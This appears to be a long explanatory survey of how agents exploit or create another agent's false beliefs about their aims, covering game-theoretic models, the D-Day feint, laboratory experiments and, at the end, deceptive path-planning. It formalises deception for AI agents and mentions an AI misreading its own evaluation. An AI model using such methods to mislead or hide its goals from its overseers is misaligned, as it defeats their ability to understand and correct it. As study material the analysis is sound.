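# Agents who know that another agent is mistaken about their intentions: models, cases and evidence

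## What it means to know that another agent is wrong about your aims

Agents, whether people, armies, firms or computer programs, act partly on guesses about what other agents want or plan. Such a guess can be wrong, and the agent it concerns can often tell. A poker player with a strong hand may see that her opponent thinks she is bluffing. A patient who has come for the drug itself may see that his doctor thinks he wants relief from pain. Game theorists, AI researchers and psychologists all study such situations, mostly under other headings: games with incomplete information, opponent modelling, theory of mind and deception.

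Here, an agent's *aim* is whatever it is trying to bring about, including its preferences and planned actions. The *mistaken agent* has a false belief about the other agent's aim. The *informed agent* knows that the belief is false, and this knowledge can change what that agent ought to do.

### The structure

Here, A is the informed agent, B is the mistaken agent, and Bel(B: p) means "B believes that p". The basic structure has four parts.

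1. A wants x.
2. Bel(B: A wants y), where y is different from x.
3. Bel(A: Bel(B: A wants y)), and A is right about this.
4. B gives no weight to the possibility that A wants something else and is using B's mistake.

Agent B's belief about what agent A wants is a first-order belief. A's belief about B's belief is second-order, and so on. A already knows its own aim, so to see that B is wrong, it only has to find out what B believes.

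If B is certain that A wants y, the last line follows automatically, because B gives zero probability to every case in which A wants x, including those in which A takes advantage. If B only thinks y is likely, the line is a separate and strong assumption, because B could ask what A would do if A wanted x and knew that B expected y, and could prepare for that.

Suppose now that B also believes, correctly, that A knows what B thinks: Bel(B: Bel(A: Bel(B: A wants y))). This third-order belief doesn't protect B, who takes it to mean only that A has noticed that B understands A, and may even find that reassuring. B would be protected by the thought "A knows that my belief is false", but can't think this while still holding the belief. B can therefore keep adding true layers ("A knows that I know that A knows") and remain fooled, because every layer depends on the same false first-order belief.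 If B is less than certain of that belief, though, B can suspect that A wants x and is counting on B to expect y.

Bridewell and Isaac (2011), in *Recognizing Deception*, show what it takes for a computer program to represent suspicion about a speaker's motives. In one scenario, a patient in an emergency department complains of a terrible headache, reports an allergy to Tylenol and mentions that Vicodin helped last time. Vicodin contains a narcotic and the same painkiller as Tylenol, so the reported allergy is inconsistent with Vicodin having helped. A naive physician assumes the patient wants pain relief, stores each statement as a fact and ends up with a contradiction about drugs. She may well resolve it by offering ibuprofen, without considering the patient's motives. A sceptical physician stores each statement as something the patient wants her to believe. In Bridewell and Isaac's notation,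 the headache becomes (B Patient (G (B Physician (has-headache Patient)))), where B marks a belief and G a goal. She can then work out that she would prescribe Vicodin if she believed all of it, and ask whether that is what the patient wants.

In their program, an agent attributes its own beliefs to everyone else unless something explicitly blocks this. The default was chosen to reduce computation, but it also suggests why real agents so often satisfy the fourth line. Assuming that the other party sees the situation as you do takes less effort than also keeping track of what they would like you to think. The extra effort is usually unnecessary, since most patients who report headaches do have them.

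### Mistakes about the world and mistakes about aims

Developmental psychologists have a standard test for whether a child can represent someone else's mistaken belief. Wimmer and Perner (1983; abstract reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*) showed two sketches to children aged three to nine. In each, a character puts an object in one place and leaves, and someone moves it while he is away. The children had to point to where he would look when he returned. None of the 3–4-year-olds pointed to the original place in both sketches, compared with 57% of the 4–6-year-olds and 86% of the 6–9-year-olds. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that children all over the world shift from consistently wrong to consistently right answers, typically in the preschool years.

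Wimmer and Perner then continued the story, with the character wanting either to tell a friend where the object was or to mislead a rival. Of the children who had understood his mistake, 85% also saw that he would send the friend to the old place and the rival to the new one, so that his attempt to mislead the rival would reveal the object's true location. These children could work out what the character would do from his false belief and his stated intention, which is the skill an informed agent needs.

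The task differs from the four-line structure in one respect. The character is wrong about where an object is, but nobody in the story is wrong about what anyone wants. The object's location stays fixed while the agents reason about it, whereas the informed agent partly controls its own aim. Once A learns what B expects, A can change its plan and so choose to make B's belief true or false. Everything A does in B's sight is also evidence about A's aim, so A may reveal that aim by acting to exploit B's mistake.

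Early work on machine theory of mind treated goals and false beliefs separately. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict what simulated agents would do next from observing them move about a grid. In one experiment the network learned to infer the agents' goals, and in others to recognise that agents with a limited view held false beliefs about the grid. But the network only observed these agents, each of which was alone in its grid, and it had no aims there that an agent could be wrong about.

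### A courier and a guard

An example shows how much an agent can gain from knowing that another is wrong about its aims. A courier wants to leave a town by the north gate. She gets a payoff of 1 if she leaves through it unwatched, −1 if the guard catches her there, and 0 if she waits. The guard wants to catch her but can watch only one gate. He puts probability 0.8 on her using the south gate and 0.2 on the north.

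The guard believes he will catch her with probability 0.8 if he watches the south gate and 0.2 if he watches the north, so he watches the south.

A courier who knows nothing about the guard's belief and thinks him equally likely to be at either gate has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 from setting out, which is no better than waiting. A courier who knows what the guard believes can predict that he will stand at the south gate, so she goes north and gets 1. Her second-order belief therefore raises her expected payoff from 0 to 1. The belief can help her even if she is uncertain. If she gives probability q to the guard's leaning south, her expected payoff from setting out is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, so she should go whenever q is above one half.

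The guard's choice depends only on whether his probability for the south gate is above or below one half, so a guard at 0.51 serves the courier as well as a guard at 0.99. Once that probability falls below one half, he moves to the north gate. A courier who notices the change waits and gets 0. A courier who acts on yesterday's knowledge of his mistake, which is now out of date, sets out and gets −1, which is worse than if she had known nothing and stayed at home.

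The guard's confidence does affect how much evidence it takes to change his mind. A belief of 0.8 in the south gate means odds of 4 to 1. If someone reports seeing the courier on the north road, and such a report is five times as likely when she is heading north as when she is heading south, the odds fall to 4 to 5. The guard's belief in the south gate drops to about 0.44, and he changes gates. If his belief had started at 0.51, almost any rumour that she was heading north would have made him switch. The courier therefore has a reason to keep off the north road until the last moment, even if she would otherwise prefer to take it. *Stealth* requires that an action give the mistaken agent no reason to revise its false belief.

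### Types and the common prior

Game theorists had to deal with beliefs about beliefs well before they had a convenient way to represent them. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, starts with two players who do not know each other's payoffs. Player 1 must form an expectation about player 2's payoffs, then about what player 2 expects player 1's payoffs to be, and so on without end. Harsanyi thought this regress was the basic reason the theory of such games had made so little progress.

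Harsanyi avoided this problem by representing everything private about a player as a single object, the player's *type*. A type specifies what the player wants and believes, including beliefs about the other players' types. In his model, a lottery draws a type for every player before the game begins. Each player sees only their own draw, but they all know the odds. The players then know the rules of the game completely and lack only some information about what has happened in it, a situation game theory already had tools to analyze.

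The odds of the lottery are the *common prior*. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Games* gives the condition in one line: there is a single distribution π over states of the world and types such that, for every player i and every type tᵢ,

pᵢ(· | tᵢ) = π(· | tᵢ).

A player of a given type believes what anyone would believe after starting from π and learning that player's type. Players can therefore disagree only because they have seen different things.

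The common prior assumption rules out the clearest form of the structure above, in which B is certain of something false. Suppose the courier is northbound, the guard is of type g, and the common prior gives this combination a positive probability, π(north, g) > 0. The probability the guard gives to her being northbound is then π(north, g) divided by π(g), which is positive, so he cannot be certain that she is southbound. A guard who is certain of the wrong gate can therefore share a prior with the courier only if that prior gave the actual situation zero probability. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, prove that the assumption fails in this way for an AI system that misreads its own evaluation.

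A common prior still allows a milder error. Suppose 80% of the couriers in this town head south, and a guard who puts the chance that a courier is heading south at 80% meets one heading north. He is wrong about her only through bad luck, because his belief about couriers in general is correct. A common prior does rule out his being wrong about couriers in general while she knows better.

Foxabbott and colleagues cite a textbook result that the situations consistent with a common prior have measure zero among all possible systems of beliefs, so a system of beliefs picked blindly would almost never have one. The result is about the space of models and does not show how often real adversaries hold beliefs that no common prior could produce. Agents who grew up with the same evidence may come fairly close to sharing one. The last part of Harsanyi's paper, *Games with Incomplete Information Played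 by \`Bayesian' Players, Part III*, separates "consistent" games, which have a common prior, from "inconsistent" ones, which do not. The middle part, *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II*, has a numerical example of how to exploit an opponent's erroneous beliefs. The topic of informed and mistaken agents is thus as old as the theory of types, although most of the later literature assumed a common prior and did not address the topic.

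### Why equilibrium leaves little room for fooling

The obstacle comes partly from the common prior and partly from the way game theorists usually predict behaviour, which is to look for a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a *best response* to the others', meaning that no other strategy would give that player a higher expected payoff. The usual interpretation is that each player correctly anticipates how the others will play. In poker, for example, players may not know what cards the others hold, but they know how someone holding any given cards would bet.

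In the courier example, suppose first that everyone knows the courier wants the north gate, and that the guard gets 1 for catching her and 0 otherwise. If she sets out with positive probability, his best response is to watch the north gate, so she would do better to wait. In every equilibrium she waits and gets 0, and he watches the north gate with probability at least one half.

The uncertainty can be restored in a version where 80% of couriers want the south gate, 20% want the north, both kinds have the same payoffs for their own gate, and everybody knows all of this. If the guard watched the south gate more than half the time, northbound couriers would set out and southbound ones would stay at home, so he would do better at the north gate. If he watched it less than half the time, the reverse would happen. In equilibrium, he therefore watches each gate exactly half the time. The southbound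 couriers, who are four times as numerous, set out at a quarter of the rate of the northbound ones, and no courier can expect more than 0. The guard still believes that a courier is 80% likely to want the south gate, but couriers can no longer gain from this belief because he allows for their knowing it. In the original example, the courier gained 1 because the guard treated her choice of gate as independent of what she knew about him.

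Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, considers a sender who knows the truth and a receiver who hears only a message. He calls a message deceptive if another available message would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth. Deception in this sense can survive in equilibrium. Suppose two states, good and bad, are equally likely, and the sender always reports "good" in the good state and half the time in the bad one. A receiver who understands this and hears "good" assigns probability two thirds to the good state. If the state is bad, he is worse informed than an honest report would have left him, even though he reasoned correctly. Sobel points out that if deception is instead defined as inducing statistically irrational beliefs, there is none in equilibrium. The receiver's beliefs are right on average, so nobody can systematically mislead him.

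To study an agent that stays wrong, modellers have to give up some assumption, and some drop the common prior. Foxabbott and colleagues do this with influence diagrams, which are graphs of the agents' decisions, observations and payoffs. Each agent has its own diagram of the game and beliefs about which diagrams the others have in mind. Nash equilibria still exist in this framework if everything is finite and no agent forgets what it has seen or done, but Foxabbott and colleagues distrust them, with good reason. Suppose the guard is certain that the courier is southbound. An equilibrium must then specify what a southbound courier would do, because the guard responds to that plan. The real courier knows that she is not southbound, so her plan for that case does not affect her expected payoff, and any plan, even a random one, counts as a best response. The guard can therefore end up preparing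 for behaviour that no sensible southbound courier would show. In larger models, an equilibrium may not exist at all. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) recalls a known game with finitely many actions that has no Bayesian equilibrium when the space of types is rich enough. It proves that, for a wide class of games, an equilibrium exists if every player's beliefs are absolutely continuous with respect to a single reference distribution in which the payoff state and the players' types are independent. This means that the reference distribution gives positive probability to every event to which any player gives positive probability.

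Other modellers limit how many layers an agent can think through, an approach Foxabbott and colleagues favour for realistic agents. In their scheme, an agent at the lowest layer treats everyone else's behaviour as a fixed part of its surroundings, as the guard in the original example does. An agent one layer up works out the lower agent's best response and then chooses its own, and so on. No agent needs beliefs about infinitely many layers, and none expects random behaviour from an agent it considers rational.

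A modeller can also keep the agent's depth of reasoning unchanged and let its model of its opponent be inaccurate. The guard might reason carefully about a courier who responds to him and still be wrong about her payoffs. Hypergames allow this by giving each player a separate version of the game. Recursive models, in which one agent has a model of how another agent learns, allow it in part. The three relaxations overlap in practice. An agent that stops reasoning early usually ends up with a wrong model of its opponent, and a modeller can often describe the same mistake in terms of any of the three.

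### Deception and exploitation

We have not yet said where the guard's belief came from. He may have formed it from last month's traffic, or the courier may have planted it. Her best action is the same either way, but people judge the two cases differently, and a designer who wants to prevent deception has to be able to tell them apart.

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, start from a definition in the philosophical literature: to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one does not oneself believe to be true. They then turn belief and intention into matters of behaviour, so that nobody has to settle whether a machine has a mind. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition to be true and would have acted differently had it known it to be false. An agent intends to influence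 something if that influence was the reason for its decision, the test being that it would have decided otherwise had the effect already been in place. On this basis a signaller S deceives a target T about a proposition when

- S intends to bring about T's decision,
- T believes the proposition and it is false, and
- S does not believe it.

Their main example is a war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. A weak defender prefers to retreat and a strong one prefers to hold its ground, so the attacker's uncertainty is partly about the defender's preferences. The defender gains 2 if it is not attacked and 1 for doing what its type prefers. The attacker wants to attack only a weak defender. In one equilibrium, the defender always holds its ground and the attacker attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak defender then gets 2 by holding and would get only 1 by retreating.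 The attacker never attacks. It would behave the same way if it knew the defender was strong, and would attack if it knew the defender was weak, so by the behavioural test it believes the defender is strong. When the defender is weak, all three conditions hold: the attacker's belief is false, the defender does not share it, and the defender held its ground to keep the attacker away.

Honest failures do not count. A submarine that sends the true position of a minefield over a noisy channel may unintentionally leave its partner with a false belief. A tennis umpire who wrongly calls a ball in believes the call and intends the player to believe it too.

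By the same test, the guard believes that the courier will use the south gate, because he acts as he would if he knew this and would have acted differently had he known it to be false. The test turns his probability of 0.8 into a yes-or-no belief, with the threshold at one half. This suits a case in which he has only two options, but it hides how close he may be to changing his mind. Ward and colleagues concede that a yes-or-no notion of belief can be less precise than a continuous one, and that behaviour may not be enough to identify an agent's beliefs and intentions.

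If the courier asks loudly about inns on the south road so that the guard will hear, she deceives him. If he formed his belief on his own and is already at his post at the south gate when she leaves by the north, she does not influence his decision and the condition on intention is not met. This is *exploitation*, which means gaining from another's false belief, whether or not one caused it. A deceiver usually exploits as well.

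The hard case lies between these, where she did nothing to create the belief but stays off the north road until dark so as not to disturb it. She seems to meet the three conditions, because she hides to influence the guard's choice of gate, he believes something false, and she does not believe it. But the philosophical definition that the conditions formalise requires *causing* a false belief, and she only let one persist. Sobel's definition is stricter. It considers what the receiver would have believed had the sender behaved differently, so silence can be deceptive whenever a more informative signal was available, whatever the sender intended. The sender has not deceived the receiver if his beliefs would have been the same whatever she did, since she is then not responsible for the error. By that standard, a courier who kept quiet when the guard would have believed her has deceived him,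 even in the case that looked like pure exploitation. This seems too strict for adversaries, as few people think that a courier owes it to the guard to reveal her route, but it may be about right for a doctor or an AI system that answers to its user.

### Counting the layers

Writers count layers of belief in different ways, so the same number can mean different things on different scales. In level-k models, which economists use for laboratory games, a level-0 player acts without thinking about the others, and a level-k player responds to players of level k − 1. Depth of mentalising, or DoM, starts one lower, at −1, with an agent that has no model of its opponent. Hypergame levels count layers of awareness that the players see different games. Only hypergame levels include error in their definition. An agent with a high number on any other scale can still be wrong about the other agent, as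 B was with its layers of true beliefs.

| Way of counting | What the number means | The guard | The courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of belief | 1: a belief about the world or another's aim; 2: a belief about another's first-order belief | 1 | 2 |
| Level-k | 0: acts without a view of the others; k: responds to level k − 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Depth of mentalising (DoM) | −1: no model of the opponent; each further layer adds 1 | 0 | 1 |
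| Hypergame level | 1: the players see different games and none of them knows it; 2: one player knows that the other's view is wrong | 1 | 2 |

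## The D-Day feint: lying about where an attack will come

In 1944 the Allies had to choose whether to land an army in German-occupied France at Calais, the obvious place, or in Normandy. In Operation Fortitude South they faked invasion preparations in the Thames Estuary, including inflatable tanks, so that the Germans would expect the landing at Calais. The Germans put too much of their defence there, and the Allies landed in Normandy. The German command, the mistaken agent in this case, knew that the Allies wanted to invade and was mistaken only about where they planned to do it.

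*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford 2001, published in 2003) reduces the episode to a small game. The Allies first announce a target. The announcement is not binding and has no direct effect on payoffs, so economists call it cheap talk. Then the Allies choose where to attack and, at the same time, the Germans choose where to defend. In each cell below, the Allies' payoff comes first.

| | Germans defend Normandy | Germans defend Calais |
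|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | a, −a | 0, 0 |
| Allies attack Normandy | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |

The number a is greater than 1 because an unexpected attack would have been easier at Calais. Whatever one side gains, the other loses. The examples below use a = 1.4, as Crawford does in his illustration.

### Why the announcement should carry no information

Suppose first that nobody can announce anything. The Allies can't always attack Calais, because the Germans would then always defend it. If the Allies attack Calais with probability p, the Germans lose 1.4p on average by defending Normandy and 1 − p by defending Calais. These losses are equal when p = 1/2.4, or about 0.42. By the same reasoning, the Germans defend Normandy with probability 0.42, and the Allies can expect a payoff of about 0.58. The Allies attack Calais, the better target, less than half the time because the Germans defend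 it more often.

Adding the announcement does not change how either side plays in equilibrium if both are fully rational and know that they both are. If the announcement gave any useful hint about the Allies' plans, the Germans would use it to defend better. Any gain to the Germans is a loss to the Allies, who could avoid it by announcing the same thing whatever they intended. Announcing the opposite of the truth would not help, because the Germans would learn to reverse it. The announcement is therefore uninformative, and the Germans ignore it.

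*Modeling Strategic Communication* (Crawford, 2017) sets out two puzzles about the feint. One is why the Germans let an enemy's message influence them when it was easy to send and easy to fake. The other is why the Allies, if they expected to fool the Germans, didn't feint at Normandy and attack the better target.

Hendricks and McAfee had already tried to explain the feint while still assuming equilibrium. In their model, an attacker divides a real force between two places, the defender sees a noisy signal of the division, and some misdirection occurs in equilibrium. Crawford objected that inflatable tanks cost so little that they are closer to talk than to a large diversion of troops. He also pointed out that the two places in their model are interchangeable, so it can't explain why the feint was at Calais rather than Normandy.

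### Truth-tellers, liars, believers and inverters

Crawford's own solution was to drop the assumption that everyone is fully rational. He had seen the need for this long before, as a college sailor. In *Gray Eminence?* (2010), he recalls a skipper who started races by sailing along the wrong side of the starting line and swinging round the buoy at the last moment. A boat making an orthodox start had the right of way and could have blocked him. In equilibrium a boat would have done so, but nobody did, even in top-level races and even when the other crews had seen the trick before. The skipper did well by predicting what his opponents would actually do rather than what they should have done.

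The game therefore has some players who follow fixed rules, alongside strategic ones. The rules come from level-k reasoning, starting here from a sender who tells the truth and a receiver who believes him. A sender one step up expects to be believed, so he lies. A receiver who expects a liar inverts the message, and a sender who expects that receiver tells the truth. Further steps only repeat the pattern, which leaves four kinds of behaviour:

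- Truth-tellers announce Calais and attack Calais.
- Liars announce Normandy and attack Calais.
- Believers defend the announced place.
- Inverters defend the other place.

Both kinds of rule-following sender attack Calais. The more calculating ones expect to fool the defender, so they choose the bigger prize.

A truthful message can also deceive an inverter, someone who believes the opposite of what they are told. Crawford's example comes from the Chinese historical novel *Three Kingdoms*. The defeated general Cao Cao can flee by an easy main road or the awful Huarong Road. His pursuer Kongming waits on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao reasons that a show of force signals weakness, takes the Huarong Road and walks into the ambush.

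Strategic players, who make no such fixed assumption, know how common each kind of player is but not which kind they are facing. They choose best responses to the whole population, including other strategic players. A strategic sender is therefore like the informed agent but less certain, as was the courier who gave only some probability to the guard's leaning south.

### The best message and the best target

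Let b be the share of believers among the defenders, i the share of inverters and s the share of strategic defenders, so that b + i + s = 1. Suppose for the moment that strategic defenders protect Calais whatever they hear. The Allies then have four plans.

| Announce | Attack | Defenders who leave the target open | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normandy | Calais | believers | a × b |
| Calais | Calais | inverters | a × i |
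| Calais | Normandy | believers and strategic defenders | b + s |
| Normandy | Normandy | inverters and strategic defenders | i + s |

If believers outnumber inverters, the best message is a lie, whichever place the Allies attack. What remains is to compare a × b with b + s, which is the same as 1 − i. The Allies should therefore feint at Calais and attack Normandy whenever

a × b + i < 1.

If 45% of defenders are believers, 15% are inverters and 40% are strategic, announcing Normandy and attacking Calais gives the Allies an expected payoff of 1.4 × 0.45 = 0.63. Announcing Calais and attacking Normandy gives 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85, well above both 0.63 and the 0.58 they could expect if everyone were rational.

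Suppose that 60% of senders are liars, 20% are truth-tellers and 20% are strategic. A strategic defender would then protect Calais whichever message he hears. If he hears "Normandy", the sender is a liar who will attack Calais. If he hears "Calais", the sender is equally likely to be a truth-teller who will attack Calais or a strategic sender who will attack Normandy. The defender would lose 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 on average by protecting Normandy but only 0.5 by protecting Calais. In general, he protects Calais after hearing "Calais" as long as there are fewer strategic senders than a times the number of truth-tellers.

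A strategic German general loses to the feint without having reasoned badly. He knows there is an even chance that the attack will come in Normandy, and he accepts that risk because a surprise at Calais would be worse. The abstract of *Lying for Strategic Advantage* can describe rational players as "not themselves fooled" in this sense. He is like the guard who has the correct odds about couriers but happens to be wrong on the day. His average loss over all senders is 0.2, compared with 1.04 for the believer, who gives no weight to a feint and is the truly mistaken agent. The inverter, who expects an attack on Normandy when he hears "Calais", is right about the strategic sender, but not because he has understood him.

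The calculation also answers the second puzzle. An attack on Calais can surprise only rule-following defenders. If strategic senders attacked Calais too, every sender would attack Calais, and no strategic defender would leave it open. The Allies can surprise a strategic defender only at Normandy, which he is more willing to leave exposed. By attacking there, the Allies gain 0.4 less from each success but succeed against many more opponents.

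### Exploitation and protection

Crawford finds two main families of equilibria. In the first, which includes the one just described, strategic players choose a definite plan and profit from the rule-followers. This family arises when strategic players are rare, as he thinks they usually are, and the plan they choose depends on the mix of rule-followers. With three believers to every inverter and three liars to every truth-teller, the Fortitude pattern is an equilibrium when believers make up less than 58% of defenders and strategic senders make up less than 26% of senders, ranges which Crawford considers plausible. If believers make up more than 58% of defenders, strategic senders announce Normandy and attack Calais, because there are enough believers to make the larger prize worth pursuing. If inverters outnumber believers, strategic senders deceive by telling the truth.

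When strategic players are common on both sides, strategic senders no longer gain by exploiting believers. Consider an example with the same three-to-one proportions, but in which 70% of each side is strategic. If all the strategic senders announced Calais and attacked Normandy, about 90% of the senders announcing Calais would be going to Normandy, so strategic defenders would go there too. In equilibrium, strategic senders instead vary both message and target so that, after either announcement, the attack comes at Calais with probability 0.42, as in the game without announcements. Strategic defenders adjust in the same way. Every sender, honest or not, then has an expected payoff of 0.58, and every defender has an expected loss of 0.58. The believer still believes the announcement but is no worse off for it, because the strategic defenders have made the feint unprofitable on average.

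When believers outnumber inverters, Crawford's conditions for this second family are that believers make up less than 1/(1 + *a*) of defenders and that strategic senders outnumber truth-tellers by more than *a* to one. The second condition alone is enough to make the simple feint fail. Protecting everyone requires more strategic senders, because those bound for Normandy must outnumber the rule-following senders bound for Calais by *a* to one. Strategic senders must therefore make up at least *a*/(1 + *a*) of all senders, which is 58% here. There are also hybrid cases in which strategic senders randomise only their message and keep a smaller advantage.

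This is one explanation of why a mistake can persist. While strategic players are rare, they earn more than rule-followers, so one would expect people to imitate them and their numbers to grow. Once they are common enough to equalise the payoffs, believers are no worse off for being mistaken, and people have no reason to switch. Crawford suggests that believers and strategic players could then coexist indefinitely.

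### Correct averages and a wrong inference

Crawford's believers are mistaken because the modeller gave them a bad rule. In *Towards a Theory of Deception*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2005) instead model an agent who reasons from true information and still gets the wrong answer. The agent knows how an opponent behaves on average over a group of situations, but not how the behaviour varies within the group. It adopts the simplest theory that fits the averages, then updates correctly by Bayes' rule.

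Ettinger and Jehiel illustrate this with the Grimms' tale of the wolf and the seven young kids. The kids know that a wolf has a rough voice and black feet, and they are right that a visitor with a soft voice and a white paw is usually not a wolf. But they have told the wolf what they are looking for, and he has softened his voice and whitened his feet. The kids don't take into account that their cues are no longer reliable in this situation. Ettinger and Jehiel connect this mistake to psychologists' fundamental attribution error, the tendency to underrate how much a particular situation shapes someone's behaviour.

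In their main worked example, two players play a zero-sum game twice and add up their payoffs. The table shows how much Row gains and Column loses in each round.

| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays U | 5 | 3 |
| Row plays D | 0 | 7 |
| Row plays B | 5.5 | 0 |

With two fully rational players, Row can expect 70/9, or about 7.8, over the two rounds. Suppose instead that Row is equally likely to be rational or coarse. A coarse Row knows only that Column plays L half the time overall, so it plays U in both rounds. A rational Row plays U in the first round and D in the second. Column knows that the coarse type always plays U and that the rational type plays U half the time, but doesn't know that the rational type always plays U in the first round.

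In the first round, Column expects Row to play U with probability 3/4. Column therefore plays L, which has an expected loss of 3.75, compared with 4 for R. Row plays U. Column believes that a coarse Row always plays U and a rational Row plays it half the time, so Column raises the probability that Row is coarse from 1/2 to 2/3. Column now expects U with probability 5/6 and switches to R. A rational Row then plays D and gets 7, for a total of 12 over the two rounds. A fully rational Column would have realised that both types play U in the first round, so seeing U reveals nothing about Row's type. It would have played L again in the second round, and Row would have got 0 from D.

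To deceive Column, Row plays U in the first round and earns 5 rather than the 5.5 it would have earned from B, because B would have spoiled the second round. More importantly, Column's expected loss is 10, well above the 7.8 it could have guaranteed by ignoring Row's behaviour and randomising. In Crawford's model, only players who follow fixed rules do worse than they could guarantee. Here Column does worse even though it works out a best response, because it misreads the evidence.

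The two theories also differ on the effect of experience. Someone who had watched many invasions might stop being a believer. Ettinger and Jehiel assume that learning has finished and the averages will not become more accurate. More data of the same kind would not help the mistaken agent, who needs to sort the data differently, for example by separating what an enemy does early on from what he does when the stakes are highest. Jehiel (2026), in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, argues that in complex environments nobody could collect enough evidence to correct every possible mistake, so people fall back on aggregate statistics. This is plausible for a bank or an army that faces many opponents, but less so for a single invasion, unless the defender is drawing on other campaigns.

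### What people do in the laboratory

*Deceived while Rational* (Crawford, 2019) describes an experiment in which Wang, Spezio and Camerer tested level-k reasoning about lies. A sender saw a number S from 1 to 5 and sent a message from 1 to 5. A receiver, who saw only the message, then chose an action from 1 to 5. The receiver did best by choosing S, and the sender did best if the receiver chose S + b, where b was 0, 1 or 2 depending on the treatment. When b is 2, in every equilibrium the message carries no information and the receiver ignores it and chooses 3.

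With b = 0, senders told the truth and receivers believed them, as the theory predicts. With b = 1 or 2, senders exaggerated upwards, but their messages still carried more information than equilibrium allows. Receivers trusted the messages too much, so their actions were on average higher than S and higher than was best for them given how senders behaved. A level-k model predicts this pattern. When b is 1 and the number is 2, a first-level sender says 3, hoping that the receiver will take it literally, and a second-level sender says 4, expecting the receiver to subtract 1. Crawford reports that many choices matched one of the first three levels. The experiment supports the idea that people start from the literal meaning of a message and discount it by a limited amount. It is only indirect evidence about mistaken aims, because the receivers knew exactly what the sender wanted and were wrong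 about how much the sender would exaggerate to get it.

Brocas and colleagues, whose results Crawford also reports, studied a related failure in a game without messages. Two players each decided whether to bet, knowing that if either refused, both would get 10. If both bet, the payoffs depended on which of three equally likely states had occurred.

| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
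| Player 1 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 30 | 5 |

Player 1 learned only whether the state was C, and player 2 only whether it was A. If player 1 knows that the state is A or B, the average payoff of 15 makes betting tempting. But player 2 will refuse in state A, so the bet can go ahead only in state B, where player 1 gets 5. Player 1 should therefore refuse unless the state is C. If player 2 follows this reasoning, they will expect any accepted bet to be in state C and refuse too, so there should be no betting. But half the subjects bet. Brocas and colleagues found groups of subjects matching each of the first three levels, and another group whose choices fitted none of them.

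*An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2016) reports the experiment closest to the situation of an informed and a mistaken agent. Each receiver faced the same sender for twenty periods. The sender was either a machine that always told the truth or a human who wanted the receiver to be wrong. In every period, the sender reported on the state, the receiver stated a belief about it, and the receiver then learned whether the report was true. One period counted more than the others; in the published version, which has the same title, it was the fifth.

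A receiver who considers only how often hostile senders lie on average should be reassured by four true reports in a row. Suppose, for illustration, that half the senders are honest machines and the other half are hostile humans who lie half the time over the whole game. The receiver would calculate a 1 in 16 chance that a hostile sender tells the truth four times, and by the fifth period would be 94% sure of facing a machine. A receiver who considered the timing would see that a hostile sender has every reason to be truthful until then. Human senders told the truth up to the key period and then lied much more often than sequential equilibrium, the standard solution for such games, predicts. By the fifth period, a sender who does this is relying on the receiver being wrong about what he wants.

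This is evidence against the standard prediction, but weaker evidence for coarse averaging in particular. A believer in Crawford's sense would fall for the same tactic, as would anyone who hadn't noticed that one period mattered more. Separating these explanations would require examining how receivers' stated beliefs change over the first four periods. Averaging implies that trust rises gradually with each true report, while a believer should trust the first report as much as the fourth.

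### Can assumed fools explain anything?

One objection to these models is that a modeller who may assume that players are foolish can explain any outcome. The modeller can call the Germans believers because they believed the message they received, and call Cao Cao an inverter because he disbelieved his. In *Deceived while Rational*, Crawford considers a version of this objection, asking how anyone could pick the right model from "the plethora of logically possible non-equilibrium models". He replies that experiments have already narrowed the choice. People who meet a game for the first time tend to start from a naive picture of the other player and reason a small number of steps from there, but they are otherwise rational and understand the game. They therefore choose what equilibrium predicts in simple games, and depart from it in harder ones in ways that the model specifies in advance.

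The reply works well for laboratory experiments, where a researcher can estimate the share of people at each level and check whether the same shares predict new choices. It is weaker for D-Day, because nobody measured the share of believers in the German command. If that share were large enough, the same model would predict a feint at Normandy instead, so the success of the actual feint can't test the model.

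Modelers also have some freedom in choosing the starting point. Experimenters usually assume that the most naive player chooses at random in games without messages, but that the most naive sender tells the truth in games with them. This is sensible, since people hear the literal meaning of a statement first, but Crawford himself describes the evidence for it as limited. The levels assigned to players can also vary. In his 2017 lecture, Kongming reasons at level 2 or a higher even level and Cao Cao at level 1 or a higher odd one, while in 2019 the same two quotations from the novel put them at levels 3 and 2. Kongming is one step ahead of Cao Cao either way, and only that difference matters for the ambush.

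Ettinger and Jehiel have less freedom than Crawford to assume a convenient error, because the averages their players rely on must match what opponents really do. But the modeller still decides which situations the mistaken agent lumps together, and a different grouping can make the deception disappear. If Column had kept separate records for the two rounds, the rational Row's trick would have failed.

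## Planning a route or a defence around an observer's wrong guess

The Allies could fake an army with few resources, but an agent that has to travel while being watched has less freedom, because each step towards its destination is also evidence of where it is going. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) gives the example of a convoy taking a VIP to one of five places. An observer will send an assassin once he knows which one, so the planner wants a route that keeps the observer from finding out until it is too late.

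### Guessing a destination from the route so far

Programs that infer an agent's aim from its actions perform *goal recognition*. They usually assume that the agent is fairly efficient. Suppose a traveller started at s and is now at n. If she is heading for g, her whole journey will cost at least what she has already spent plus the cheapest route from n to g. The observer compares this with the cheapest route from s to g to see how wasteful the journey would be. What she has already spent is the same for every candidate goal, so he can leave it out and compare only

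costdif(g) = C(n, g) − C(s, g),

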